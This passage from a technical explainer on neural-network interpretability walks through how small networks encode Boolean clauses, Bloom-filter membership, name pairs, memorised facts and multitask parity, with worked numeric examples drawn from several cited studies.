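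Emneby and colleagues trace the failure to how least squares assigns weights. Along each principal direction of the activity, the probe's weight is the activity's covariance with the target divided by its variance. A direction in which the activity hardly varies can therefore get a very large weight from a slight correlation, even if the network doesn't use that direction. The penalty limits these weights. The same problem appeared in a small transformer for which they had every possible input sequence up to the relevant length, so sampling error couldn't have caused it there.

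The opposite mistake is also possible. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the activity corresponding to the objects, but changing those parts had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, changing the same parts did affect the answer, even though probes read the count from them poorly.

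## Boolean formulas and set membership: shared codes and three ways they end

Newgas's readout used all 4,950 ANDs, so no pair of inputs had a special role in the task. A Boolean formula depends on only some combinations of inputs, and a network can save neurons by computing only those. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on such formulas. Each combination got its own set of neurons, which the researchers could find from the signs of the weights alone. As the formulas grew, the networks ran out of room for these sets and began to make errors.

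### One set of neurons for each clause

Their introductory example is a network with 16 inputs, each 0 or 1, a hidden layer of 16 ReLU neurons and a single output. It learns a formula with eight clauses, such as "x₃ AND x₁₁", that is true if at least one clause is true. Every input belongs to exactly one clause. The network learned from 30,000 random examples, each with two to six inputs set to 1, and the formula was true for half of them.

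Adler and Shavit had already designed a circuit for tasks of this kind. To compute x₃ AND x₆, it connects both inputs to the same few neurons with weight 1 and gives those neurons a bias of −1, so each computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1). The two inputs share a codeword by design, an approach Adler and colleagues call feature channel coding. The random sparse construction instead relies on some neurons happening to receive both inputs.

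The trained network did something similar. Among the neurons with a positive outgoing weight, the two inputs of a clause had almost identical incoming weights. The neurons where both weights are positive form the clause's codeword.

| Clause | Neurons in its codeword |
|---|---|
| x₃ AND x₁₁ | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x₉ AND x₁₃ | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x₅ AND x₁₂ | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

The codewords overlap. Neuron 4, for example, serves four clauses, so it responds when x₃ and x₄ are on, even though they belong to different clauses and the formula is false. But x₃ and x₄ share only neurons 0 and 4, while x₃ and x₁₁ share six neurons.

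Neurons with negative outgoing weights counteract the remaining false signal. Their weights for the two inputs of a clause tend to have opposite signs, so the inputs cancel when both are on. Neuron 3, for example, has positive weights for x₃ and x₄ and a negative weight for x₁₁. Suppose that all incoming weights are 1 or −1, the codeword neurons have a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of 1, and neuron 3 has no bias and an outgoing weight of −2. A positive score means "true".

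| Inputs on | Codeword neurons on | Value of neuron 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ and x₁₁ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 2 | 2 | −2 |

An analyst can recover the formula without running the network. Adler and colleagues took the absolute value of every incoming weight and, for each input, looked for the other input whose weights correlated best with its own. Absolute values help because the weights of paired inputs have matching signs in some neurons and opposite signs in others. Across ten random formulas at each size tested, this method almost always found every pair, as long as the network had seen enough examples to do well on new ones.

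Negated variables fit the same scheme. For the clause "x₈ AND x₁₇ AND x₂₀ AND NOT x₂₈", the codeword neurons had positive weights for the first three inputs and a negative weight for x₂₈.

In the introductory example, the 16 neurons were enough to represent the eight clauses without sharing. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that training mixes the clauses anyway because there are many more solutions with overlapping codewords than with dedicated neurons, so gradient descent is more likely to find an overlapping one.

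### Running out of codewords

To create a shortage, they lengthened the formula while keeping the network the same size. Each clause now had four variables, all of which had to be on. The networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, and the formulas had between 2 and 64 clauses. For each combination, they trained ten networks, each on 20,000 examples of a different random formula.

Half the examples satisfied a clause. Adler and colleagues made the other half by taking a clause, switching on only three of its four variables and adding inputs from elsewhere. True and false examples both had four to six inputs on, so the network could not succeed by counting active inputs.

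A neuron belongs to a clause's codeword if its outgoing weight and all four incoming weights from the clause's variables are positive. With 64 neurons and four clauses, the average codeword had about 14 neurons. Codewords shrank as the formula grew, which a simple count of positive weights explains.

About half the neurons have positive outgoing weights, and about half of each neuron's incoming weights are positive. The network needs the negative incoming weights because four variables from different clauses would otherwise activate a neuron as strongly as four from the same clause. With these proportions, a network with j neurons and 32 inputs has about j/2 × 16 = 8j positive weights available for codewords. Each neuron in a codeword uses four of them, so the codewords can contain about 2j neurons in total, counting a neuron once for each codeword it appears in. That is about 2j/k neurons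 for each of k clauses.

| Neurons | Clauses | Estimated room per clause | Average found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 32 | about 14 |
| 32 | 32 | 2 | almost exactly 2 |
| 32 | 64 | 1 | slightly more than 1 |

The network has spare capacity when formulas are short, but long formulas use it up and the network begins to fail. At all three widths, training error appeared when the number of clauses roughly reached the number of neurons, which was also when the average codeword fell below 1.5 to 2 neurons.

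Adler and colleagues conclude that the network has no "Plan B" once it can't fit enough codewords. As space runs out, clauses do match neurons with three positive weights and one negative weight slightly more often than chance would predict. Adler and colleagues interpret this as a rough substitute, but it doesn't prevent the errors. Training error closely tracks the number of clauses that have no codeword at all, although the network can tolerate a few of these.

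The collapse is therefore a failure of the coding scheme, not a sudden drop to chance accuracy. Widening the layer while keeping the formula at 64 clauses had the reverse effect, producing more codewords and lower error together.

The exact limit is less certain because the match between clauses and neurons depends on having 32 inputs. By the same estimate, a network with 64 inputs should begin making errors only when there are about twice as many clauses as neurons. Adler and colleagues kept the number of inputs fixed, so they didn't test this prediction. They do report that networks can handle many more clauses when each has only two variables, which fits the idea that positive weights are the scarce resource.

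The average codeword length also means different things at different widths. If half of all weights are positive, random signs would give each clause an average of one codeword neuron in a 32-neuron network and two in a 64-neuron network, so a threshold near two is much closer to chance in the wider network. The number of clauses without a codeword is a better indicator of failure.

The codewords are also only part of the mechanism. Adler and colleagues followed a network with 32 neurons and four clauses during training. The codewords grew before the first pass through the data had finished and stopped growing by the second, when the error was still high. The error disappeared only after the neurons with negative outgoing weights had changed too. Many of them ended up with a pattern like this:

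ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 2x₄)

The neuron is 0 when all four variables are on, but when x₄ and only two of the others are on, it is 1 and lowers the output. It detects an almost complete clause, which is what the false examples contained. An analyst who looked only at the codewords could recover the formula but would miss the part of the network that rejects these examples.

### How many features could share a layer

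Adler and colleagues say they did not really achieve superposition in this experiment, because errors began when the clauses outnumbered the neurons. In theory, a layer can compute many more features than it has neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, by Adler and Shavit, proves that computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters, so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

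The bounds apply to families of tasks that one architecture must be able to perform by changing only its parameters. One family is the set of all permutations, where each task is to output the inputs in a specified order. Another contains every ordered list of m′ pairwise ANDs. Adler and Shavit also treat ANDs of more than two variables. The bounds hold even if at most two inputs are ever on at once.

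For a network that never makes errors, the proof is a counting argument. A million inputs have 1,000,000! possible orders, and each needs a different setting of the parameters. Distinguishing them takes about 18.5 million bits. Storing those bits in one square matrix, at eight bits per weight, takes about 2.3 million weights and therefore at least 1,520 neurons. Allowing some errors requires a more careful proof using Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest description of an object), but the result is similar.

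The argument applies to any activation function because it only counts descriptions, but it does not limit a network built for one fixed task. The neuron bound also assumes that the inputs and outputs are packed into the narrow layer. In the Universal-AND problem, each output has its own readout weights, so the number of parameters grows with the number of outputs even if the layer stays narrow. Circuits for that problem can therefore use fewer neurons than the bound seems to allow.

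A lack of space in the weights doesn't explain why the formula networks failed, either. Specifying 64 random clauses, each using four of 32 variables, takes only about 670 bits. A network with 32 neurons has 1,024 incoming weights, whose signs alone could hold that much. The limit that Adler and colleagues found probably comes from this way of coding clauses or from what gradient descent can find.

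Adler and Shavit also give a circuit that comes close to the lower bound. It computes any list of m′ pairwise ANDs without error, using on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and a fixed number of layers, as long as few inputs are active at once. It uses shared codewords for inputs that appear in at most m′^(1/4) of the ANDs (about 32 when m′ is a million) and other methods for inputs that appear more often. The trained formula networks learned a version of the shared codewords but were nowhere near this efficient.

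### A network that learns a Bloom filter

Adler and Shavit mention the Bloom filter, which stores a set compactly, as a way to record which features are active without computing anything from them. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. Each possible item has a few fixed positions in the row, called its hash. Adding an item means setting the bits at its positions to 1, and testing for an item means checking whether those bits are all 1.

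Suppose "cat" has positions 1, 4 and 9, and "dog" has positions 2, 4 and 11. Adding both sets positions 1, 2, 4, 9 and 11 to 1. If "fox" has positions 1, 2 and 9, the filter wrongly reports that "fox" is in the set, because "cat" and "dog" together have already set all three of its positions. A Bloom filter can produce such false positives, but it never misses an item that is in the set.

In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) reports that a small ReLU network learned a very similar method. The network's vocabulary is much larger than the width of its residual stream. On each example, k random tokens are active. The network receives the sum of their vectors, each multiplied by a random positive weight, and must give every active token a probability of 1/k and all other tokens zero. It must therefore ignore the weights and determine only which tokens are active.

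Gibson first worked out how a network with one hidden layer and a residual connection could do this exactly. Give each token a hash, and let its vector be 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere. If the random weights are always at least 1, every position covered by an active token has a value of at least 1 in the residual stream, while uncovered positions stay at 0. The hidden layer then has to reduce all the covered positions to the same value. One neuron per position can do this by computing the excess over 1, which its outgoing weight subtracts:

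x − ReLU(x − 1)

If two active tokens with weights 1.3 and 1.8 share a position, its value is 3.1, and the neuron subtracts 2.1 to leave 1. A position covered only by the first token goes from 1.3 to 1, and an uncovered one stays at 0, so the result is the row of bits in a Bloom filter.

The readout adds up the values at each token's positions. Every active token reaches the maximum score, while a token with one uncovered position scores one less. Multiplying the scores by a large enough factor makes the final softmax (which turns scores into probabilities) divide almost all the probability equally among the tokens with the maximum score.

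The trained network's weights resemble this construction. Its input weights fall into two groups, one close to zero and one clearly positive, so each token has a seemingly random binary hash. Its output weights also fall into two groups. The negative ones occur exactly where the corresponding input weights are positive, as one would expect if each neuron subtracts the excess from the tokens that use its position.

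Gibson also converted the residual stream to the neurons' coordinates and compared it before and after the hidden layer. Before the layer, the covered positions had a wide range of values, in clusters that seemed to match the number of overlapping hashes. After it, their values lay in a fairly narrow range. In every input Gibson tried, the positions separated clearly into covered and uncovered ones.

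### Rare failures instead of constant noise

On random sets of tokens, the total probability given to the correct tokens fell into two clusters. Almost always, the correct tokens received nearly all of the probability, split almost equally. In the rare lower cluster, another token's hash was completely covered, and that token received about the same share as each correct one. With ten active tokens, one false positive of this kind would leave the correct tokens with about 91% of the probability.

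Tokens with all but one position covered received a small and fairly consistent probability. Every token Gibson found that wrongly received a large share of the probability had a completely covered hash. When more tokens were active than in training, the network still divided the probability equally among them.

This differs from the pairwise-AND circuit, where every output carries some noise and halving the typical error takes four times as many neurons. Widening a Bloom filter reduces false positives much faster. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026), which looks for Bloom filters in the attention heads of language models, gives the standard approximation for the probability that an absent item passes the test:

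(1 − e^(−hn/w))^h

Here w is the number of positions, n is the number of items in the set and h is the number of positions per item. The rate is lowest when h is about 0.69w/n. The table applies the formula to an example vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, with ten active.

| Positions | Positions per token | Chance that a given inactive token passes | Expected false positives per input |
|---|---|---|---|
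| 100 | 7 | 0.8% | 41 |
| 200 | 14 | 0.007% | 0.3 |
| 300 | 21 | 0.00006% | 0.003 |

Each additional 100 positions makes false positives about 120 times rarer. With 100 positions, the method is useless for this vocabulary, but with 300 it makes an error on about one input in 365.

In the earlier networks, overlap between two active features caused interference. Here, overlap among the hashes of the active tokens in a given input helps, because together they cover fewer positions and are less likely to cover another token's hash by accident. Hashes still need to differ across the whole vocabulary.

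Gibson regards the explanation as incomplete. The hashes account for the large gap between tokens that match completely and tokens that miss one position, so they explain why false positives are rare. They do not explain why the correct tokens' probabilities are so nearly equal. The positive weights vary in size, and a rough calculation from them predicts worse performance than the network achieves.

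There is no evidence yet that language models produce their output probabilities this way. *The Anxiety of Influence* conjectures that some attention heads use a similar membership test to check whether a token has appeared before, but does not test this mechanism directly.

### Two ways to recognise a pair of names

A still smaller membership task has an unexpected solution that needs no codewords. The network receives one first name and one last name from a list of eight famous athletes and must classify whether they belong to the same person. For example, it should accept "Babe Ruth" and reject "Peyton Ruth". Each name has its own input.

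The network needs its ReLUs, as it does for exact ANDs, because any weighted sum gives "Babe Ruth" and "Peyton Manning" the same combined score as "Babe Manning" and "Peyton Ruth".

The researchers first designed a network with six neurons. Each neuron serves four athletes, and each athlete has a codeword of three neurons. A neuron adds 1 if the first name belongs to one of its four athletes, adds 1 if the last name does, and subtracts 1:

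ReLU(first name + last name − 1)

The output adds up the six neurons and subtracts 2.5. A positive result means the pair is correct. Babe Ruth has neurons 1, 2 and 3, Peyton Manning has 1, 3 and 5, and Michael Jordan has 4, 5 and 6.

| Input | Neurons on | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3, 5 | 0.5 | correct pair |
| Peyton Ruth | 1, 3 | −0.5 | not a pair |
| Babe Jordan | none | −2.5 | not a pair |

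The codewords are binary numbers. Neurons 1 and 4 represent the two values of one digit, neurons 2 and 5 those of another, and neurons 3 and 6 those of the third. Any two athletes' codewords differ in at least one digit, so a mixed name can activate at most two neurons. Doubling the number of athletes requires one more digit, or two more neurons, so 12 neurons are enough for 64 athletes. This additive method is a small example of computation in superposition, because the six neurons contain enough information to identify any of the eight pairs.

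When the researchers trained a six-neuron network on the task, they found this method in only a couple of its neurons. Others had formed pairs that detect mismatches. Each first name in such a pair has a number, and the matching last name has the same number with the opposite sign:

| First name | Number | Last name | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babe | 1 | Ruth | −1 |
| Peyton | 2 | Manning | −2 |
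| Michael | 3 | Jordan | −3 |

Let s be the sum of the two numbers. One neuron computes ReLU(s), the other computes ReLU(−s), and both lower the output. "Peyton Manning" gives s = 0, so both neurons are off. "Peyton Ruth" gives s = 1 and switches on the first, while "Babe Manning" gives s = −1 and switches on the second. If the output is ½ minus the two neurons' values, it is positive only for correct pairs.

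Two neurons can therefore handle any number of people, as long as no two people share a name. However, the network needs more numerical precision as the number of people grows. With 1,000 people, the numbers run from 1 to 1,000, and the network must still distinguish sums that differ by 1. The additive method needs more neurons, but its weights can all be 0 or 1.

This trade-off fits the counting argument. Matching N first names to N last names means choosing a permutation, which takes about N log₂N bits to specify. The additive method stores these bits in many simple weights, while the subtractive method uses fewer, more precise ones. Adler and Shavit's lower bound on neurons doesn't rule out the two-neuron solution, because each name has its own input weights and the bound assumes a fixed number of bits per weight.

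Training could also find the subtractive solution on its own. With two leaky ReLU neurons, which pass on a small fraction of negative values instead of setting them to zero, it did so reliably when the scores started out negative. Other starting points required extra measures, such as a sharply changing learning rate. The solution was fairly stable, since random noise of about 10% of each weight's size lowered its accuracy but further training restored it.

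Two neurons were enough for all eight pairs, so comparing the network's six neurons with the number of pairs overstates the pressure on it. The two methods also provide different information to later layers. The additive neurons show which athlete was recognised, so a later layer could look up that person's sport. The subtractive neurons are off for every correct pair and so indicate only that the names match. The researchers suggest that networks that need the athlete's identity may be more likely to use the additive method, but they haven't tested this.

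### Writing the weights by hand

Recognising eight pairs is simple enough to have two complete explanations, but larger memorisation tasks are harder to explain. In one, a network sees two tokens and must give a label that was assigned to the pair at random, so it has to store every pair's label as a separate fact. To test how well people understand this kind of storage, researchers challenged others to construct weights, without gradient descent, that store as many facts as a trained network of the same size.

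The test network adds an embedding of the first token to an embedding of the second, applies ReLUs without biases and reads out a score for each label. It has fewer neurons than there are input tokens. If it had one more neuron than there are input tokens, the researchers could set the weights to store a label for every possible pair. Each first token would leave only its own neuron on, and the second token would set that neuron's value to the number of the correct label. An extra neuron that is always on would provide the constants needed to turn that value into a choice of label. This solution works perfectly, but it doesn't look like anything networks learn in training.

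For narrower layers, the construction gives each label a codeword, which is a set of neurons, but it marks the correct label by switching its neurons off. Each label has a negative readout weight from every neuron in its codeword, so the correct label scores 0 and any other label with at least one active neuron in its codeword scores below 0. Switching neurons off is useful because a ReLU outputs 0 for every negative total, whereas active neurons can differ in strength.

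Each neuron must therefore be off for all facts whose labels use it, and on for as many other facts as possible. The construction does this with weights of −1, 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron must be off for the pairs (a, p), (a, q) and (b, r). The token a occurs most often, so it gets −1. The pair (b, r) has no token with weight −1, so b and r both get 0. All other tokens get 1.

| Pair | Total | Neuron | Should it be off? |
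|---|---|---|---|
| (a, p) | −1 + 1 = 0 | off | yes |
| (b, r) | 0 + 0 = 0 | off | yes |
| (c, p) | 1 + 1 = 2 | on | no |
| (a, r) | −1 + 0 = −1 | off | no |

The last row is harmless if another neuron in the wrong label's codeword is on. If all of them are off, the wrong label also scores 0 and an error becomes possible. As in Gibson's network, a wrong answer requires a complete accidental match, but here the matching neurons are inactive.

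The researchers measured the largest number of facts that each kind of network could store.

| Weights | 90% of answers correct | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| All written by hand | about 9.7 times fewer facts than trained | falls further behind as networks grow, reaching about 27 times fewer |
| Embeddings by hand, readout trained | about 3.5 times fewer | about 3.5 times fewer |

At 90% accuracy, the handwritten networks' capacity grows with size almost as fast as the trained networks' does, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Training only the handwritten networks' readout removes much of the capacity gap between the two, and the remaining factor of 3.5 comes from the embeddings.

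The trained weights also differ in kind from the handwritten ones. Trained networks seem to identify labels by which neurons are on, not by which are off. When a trained network stores no more facts than the handwritten one can, its embedding weights form three groups, roughly like the handwritten −1, 0 and 1. When it stores as many facts as it can, the groups spread out and partly merge, so the resemblance weakens.

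Other hand constructions fall short of trained networks by different amounts. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes networks that memorise a random table of bits. Trained networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, while the best hand construction stored 1.58, the information in a weight with three possible values. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) gives a formula for fact-storing layers that need 6 to 10 times as many parameters as trained ones. Earlier constructions needed at least 10 times more than that. These tasks differ from the two-token challenge, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

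*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes a construction whose capacity grows with size at the same rate as a trained network's. In preliminary tests, the researchers behind the challenge adapted it to their task and stored more facts than with their own method, even with a trained readout, but far fewer than a trained network. They doubt that gradient descent could learn anything like the construction, because it sets some weights at random and then solves a large system of equations for the rest.

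Soon after they published the challenge, one of them reported that AI agents had found handwritten solutions that stored about as many facts as trained networks, and sometimes slightly more. These solutions didn't explain how training achieves that capacity, so the agents' next task was to find constructions whose weights and neuron activity also look like those of a trained network.

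## Training one network on many parity tasks

Neurons also become scarce when one network must learn hundreds of small problems, as in multitask sparse parity, where each input is labeled with the problem to solve. Networks too narrow to learn every problem mostly learn the common ones and perform at chance on the rest. Oddly, skills mix most clearly in networks with only a handful of parity problems to learn.

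### Parity with a task label

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. In sparse parity, only a few fixed positions count, and the network has to learn which ones from examples. A network that has learned only some of them, such as two out of three, does no better than chance.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) combined many parity problems in one data set. Each input starts with a row of control bits, exactly one of which is on. The rest are task bits, each set randomly to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each control bit selects a subtask, which is to compute the parity of its own fixed set of task bits.

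Take three control bits and eight task bits:

| Control bit that is on | Task bits that count |
|---|---|
| First | 1, 4, 6 |
| Second | 2, 3, 7 |
| Third | 4, 5, 8 |

In the input 010 10110010, the second control bit is on, so the answer is the parity of task bits 2, 3 and 7. These are 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is 0. The input 001 10110010 has the same task bits, but the third control bit is on, so the answer is the parity of bits 4, 5 and 8. These are 1, 0 and 0, so the answer is 1.

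### Three neurons and a switch

The parity of three bits depends only on how many of them are on. If s is that number, three neurons are enough:

parity = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2)

As s goes from 0 to 3, the result is 0, 1, 0, 1. Other weights work too. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-neuron solution that uses x₁ − x₂ + x₃ instead of the plain count.

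A control bit c can switch these neurons on and off if each of them also receives 3c − 3:

ReLU(s + 3c − 3), ReLU(s + 3c − 4), ReLU(s + 3c − 5)

When c is 1, the extra term vanishes and the neurons compute the parity as before. When c is 0, no neuron's total can exceed zero, so all three stay off whatever the task bits are. A network built this way needs three neurons per subtask, or 1,500 for 500 subtasks.

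### Why sharing should be costly

The argument here is reasoning from the design of the task, which the experiments below can test.

In multitask parity, each subtask is rarely active, which favors superposition, but only the control bits are sparse. The task bits are on half the time, even when the active subtask doesn't use them. In the 100-function task, by contrast, an inactive feature was zero and sent nothing into the neurons it shared.

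Suppose a neuron reads the three bits of subtask A and the three bits of subtask B. Whenever A is active, B's bits add random noise to the neuron's total. The control bit only adds a constant to that total, so it can shift the neuron's threshold or turn the neuron off completely, but it can't remove the noise from B's bits while keeping the input from A's bits.

The damage is severe if the shared neurons give all six bits equal weight, because they then respond only to the total number of 1s. If the total is one, that 1 is as likely to belong to B as to A, so A's parity is equally likely to be odd or even. Over all possible inputs, the best guess about A's parity from the total is right only 56% of the time.

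Another neuron that reads only B's bits could cancel some of the noise, but B would then have its own neuron, so sharing would save little. Spreading each subtask over many neurons, with different signs for the unwanted bits, could average the noise away, but a network that is short of neurons has few to spread each subtask over. Subtasks that count the same bits could share neurons more easily, but if each subtask uses three of 100 task bits, about 91% of pairs have no bits in common.

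A narrow network should therefore learn the naive solution and drop the least frequent subtasks.

### What narrow networks drop

Michaud and colleagues used 500 subtasks, each the parity of three out of 100 task bits. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, so even the widest had only one neuron per subtask. Some subtasks appeared far more often than others, with the frequency of the subtask at rank i proportional to i^(−1.4). Each training step used 20,000 fresh examples.

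| Rank of subtask | Share of inputs | Expected examples per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5% | 6,900 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 275 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 11 |
| 500 | 0.006% | 1 |

Wider networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask had an approximate minimum network size, above which networks learned it. The order was noisy, and Michaud and colleagues suspected that the random starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns.

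They were mainly interested in scaling laws, the regular decrease in average loss as a model grows. Their explanation assumes that every subtask takes the same number of parameters to learn. A network with N parameters then learns a number of subtasks proportional to N, starting with the most frequent. If the i-th most frequent subtask has a frequency proportional to i^(−(α+1)), the total frequency of the unlearned subtasks falls roughly as N^(−α). The average loss falls smoothly even though the network learns each subtask suddenly.

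This assumption is close to the prediction from the sharing argument. If wider networks could pack subtasks into shared neurons more and more efficiently, the loss should fall faster than N^(−α). The measured exponents were somewhat below α when α was small and above it when α was large, so the assumption that each subtask takes a fixed amount of network capacity is only a first approximation.

### About four neurons per parity

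Nam and colleagues measured this more directly. They reduced the task to five subtasks, each using three of the 32 task bits, with no bits shared between subtasks. They also used squared error instead of the original cross-entropy loss, which penalises giving the correct answer a low probability.

Their mathematical model treats each subtask as a separate function with its own parameters, so learning one subtask neither helps nor hurts another. Its only adjustable number for the effect of width is how many neurons a complete parity requires. They estimated this number as four from networks trained on a single subtask, then used the fitted model to predict what networks trained on all five would learn.

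With ten neurons, the first two subtasks should use four each, leaving two for the third, which should be half learned. The table compares this prediction with the results from the trained networks. The score is based on the correlation between the output and the correct answer, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Subtask | Share of inputs | Predicted score | Score in typical runs |
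|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 20% | 1 | about 0.95 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.52 to 0.92 |
| 4 | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5% | 0 | 0 |

Eight of the ten runs that Nam and colleagues list follow this pattern of favoring more frequent subtasks. In one exception, the network skipped the third subtask but learned the fourth, scoring 0.78. In the other, it scored only 0.04 on the second subtask but 0.88 on the third.

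None of the ten networks even partly learned more than three subtasks. A hand-built network can compute three parities with nine neurons, so these networks didn't reach the capacity that dedicated neurons allow, let alone exceed it by sharing neurons. Squared error may be partly responsible, since it gave no advantage to sharing in the 100-function task either. But the 500-subtask networks trained with cross-entropy also dropped subtasks, so the loss function probably isn't the whole explanation.

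The figure of four neurons per parity also gives a rough estimate of what the 500-subtask networks could have learned. This estimate assumes that the same figure holds for the larger task and the other loss.

| Width | Subtasks learned, at four neurons each | Share of inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 48% |
| 50 | 12 | 76% |
| 100 | 25 | 84% |
| 500 | 125 | 95% |

By this estimate, the widest network would fail at 375 of its 500 subtasks but still answer about 97% of inputs correctly, counting lucky guesses. Someone looking only at average accuracy would think it had learned nearly every subtask.

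Output scores don't show which neurons compute each parity. Researchers have also estimated the number of effective features for this task, but that doesn't identify the neurons either. Michaud and colleagues studied the internals of a 500-neuron network indirectly by comparing gradients (the changes to the weights that would reduce the loss on one example). On average, gradients for two examples of the same subtask were more alike than gradients for examples of different subtasks.

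Gradients would group by subtask if each subtask had its own neurons, but this grouping is weak evidence that they do. Each control bit has its own input weights, and only examples with that bit on can change them. Gradients would therefore group by subtask to some extent even if every neuron served every subtask. A stronger test would remove neurons one at a time from a narrow network and record which parities fail.

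### Too few neurons or too little training

A network can also fail to learn a subtask because training was too slow to reach it. In the 500-subtask experiment, a lack of examples is unlikely to be the cause, because even the rarest subtask appeared about 230,000 times over 200,000 steps. Nam and colleagues found that around 800 examples of a subtask were enough in their smaller task. But a rare subtask has only a small influence on each update, so the network can still be slow to learn it.

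Michaud and colleagues expected learning time to be inversely proportional to a subtask's frequency. They measured a weaker dependence, in which learning time scaled as frequency to the power −0.81. With this exponent, the rarest of 500 subtasks would take about 1,150 times as long to learn as the most common one, instead of 6,000 times.

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two unrelated parities, one of which occurred a tenth as often as the other. The rarer parity took about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times as long, and progressed rapidly only once the network had learned the more common one. They traced this smaller delay to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

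Their explanation is easiest to follow for an optimiser that moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of the weight's gradient to choose the direction. The frequent subtask determines nearly all the signs until the network solves it. Its gradients then almost vanish, so the rare subtask determines the signs and gets full-sized updates. Adam, the optimiser in these parity experiments, also rescales updates, though less drastically.

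Liu and colleagues then repeated the 500-subtask experiment with several settings of Adam. After the same 100,000 steps, the loss fell consistently less steeply with network size under one of these settings than under the default. The number of subtasks that a given width learns therefore depends partly on the optimiser. Nam and colleagues' narrow networks are better evidence for a shortage of neurons, because their rarest subtask still made up about 5% of the data and training lasted 500,000 steps.

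Liu and colleagues also simulated what happens when tasks outnumber the available dimensions. In their model, which has no neurons, each task is a random direction in parameter space, and moving along that direction improves performance on the task. With ten dimensions and up to 100 tasks, some tasks never improved, and others became worse than guessing because their directions opposed those of more frequent tasks. In the ten-neuron parity networks, by contrast, the dropped subtasks scored 0, with no sign that learning the frequent ones had pushed them below chance.

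### Parities built from other parities

The original subtasks are independent, so learning one doesn't help a network with another. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) introduced a compositional version in which subtasks can no longer share task bits and several control bits can be on at once. The answer is then the parity of all the task bits that the active subtasks use. Inputs with one control bit on are called atomic, and those with several on are called composite.

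For example, suppose three subtasks use task bits 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. In the input 110 100 111 010, the first two control bits are on. The first and second subtasks would each give 1 alone. Together, their six bits contain four 1s, so the answer is 0. A network can also compute this composite answer as the parity of the two atomic answers, without counting all six bits.

Reusing answers in this way greatly helps training. In one experiment, four atomic subtasks of four bits each formed a composite parity of 16 bits. Networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons learned the composite in 27 of 40 runs when the data also included the atomic subtasks. With only composite examples, none of 40 runs succeeded within two billion examples.

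Depth helped as well. With a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, 19 of 40 runs succeeded, and they took longer. When that layer was widened to 361 neurons, which gives about as many parameters as the deeper network, only 16 runs succeeded. Liu and colleagues also found, in a smaller case, that a network learned a four-bit parity soon after learning the two two-bit parities that make it up, but much later when the four bits were unrelated to its other tasks.

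### Pruning one skill while another survives

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parities to find out whether different skills occupy different neurons. Each family had three atomic subtasks of three bits and their composite. The two composites are skill A and skill B. The networks had two hidden layers, and a plot of their weights showed dense connections with no obvious structure.

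They then tried to keep skill A and delete everything else. They temporarily removed neurons one at a time and scored each by how much its removal changed the loss on skill A. Finally, they pruned the network permanently, starting with the lowest-scoring neurons.

Performance on skill A usually deteriorated quickly during pruning. If each skill had its own neurons, the network would have kept A until all of B's neurons were gone. Another 1,000 training steps on A could restore performance at higher levels of pruning. That is too little training to learn the composite from scratch, so parts of the original mechanism must have survived.

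Michaud and colleagues pruned as many neurons as they could while still being able to recover 98% accuracy on skill A. Even then, they could often recover some of skill B. Some neurons had high scores for subtasks in both families.

Across five widths and five random starts, pruning for A sometimes removed B permanently and sometimes left much of it recoverable. Michaud and colleagues describe the degree of entanglement as highly dependent on the random start.

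A neuron can score high for both skills without computing something useful for both. Suppose a neuron serves only skill B, but its control bits fail to turn it off when A is active. It then adds noise from B's random task bits to the answer for A, and other neurons have to cancel that noise. Removing the neuron upsets the cancellation and damages A, even though the neuron computed nothing useful for A. The pruning results alone can't distinguish this case from one where both skills use the neuron's computation.

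The pruning method may also exaggerate the overlap. It scores neurons one at a time, so if two neurons can replace each other, both get low scores and pruning may remove both. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated method might keep one skill and remove the other more cleanly.

Recovery after pruning is weaker evidence that something survived in a language model than in the small parity networks, because a language model can relearn much of what it has lost, while long parities are very hard to learn from scratch. When Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in Python code, removing the components that seemed least relevant worked better at first than removing random ones. The difference disappeared after moderate retraining. This fits the idea that Python skills are spread over the whole model, but retraining may also have rebuilt them.

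### A penalty on whole neurons

Michaud and colleagues next trained the networks for another 10,000 steps on skill A alone, with an added penalty called the group lasso. This penalty squares each neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, adds the squares and takes the square root. It then sums the results over all neurons and multiplies the total by 0.001.

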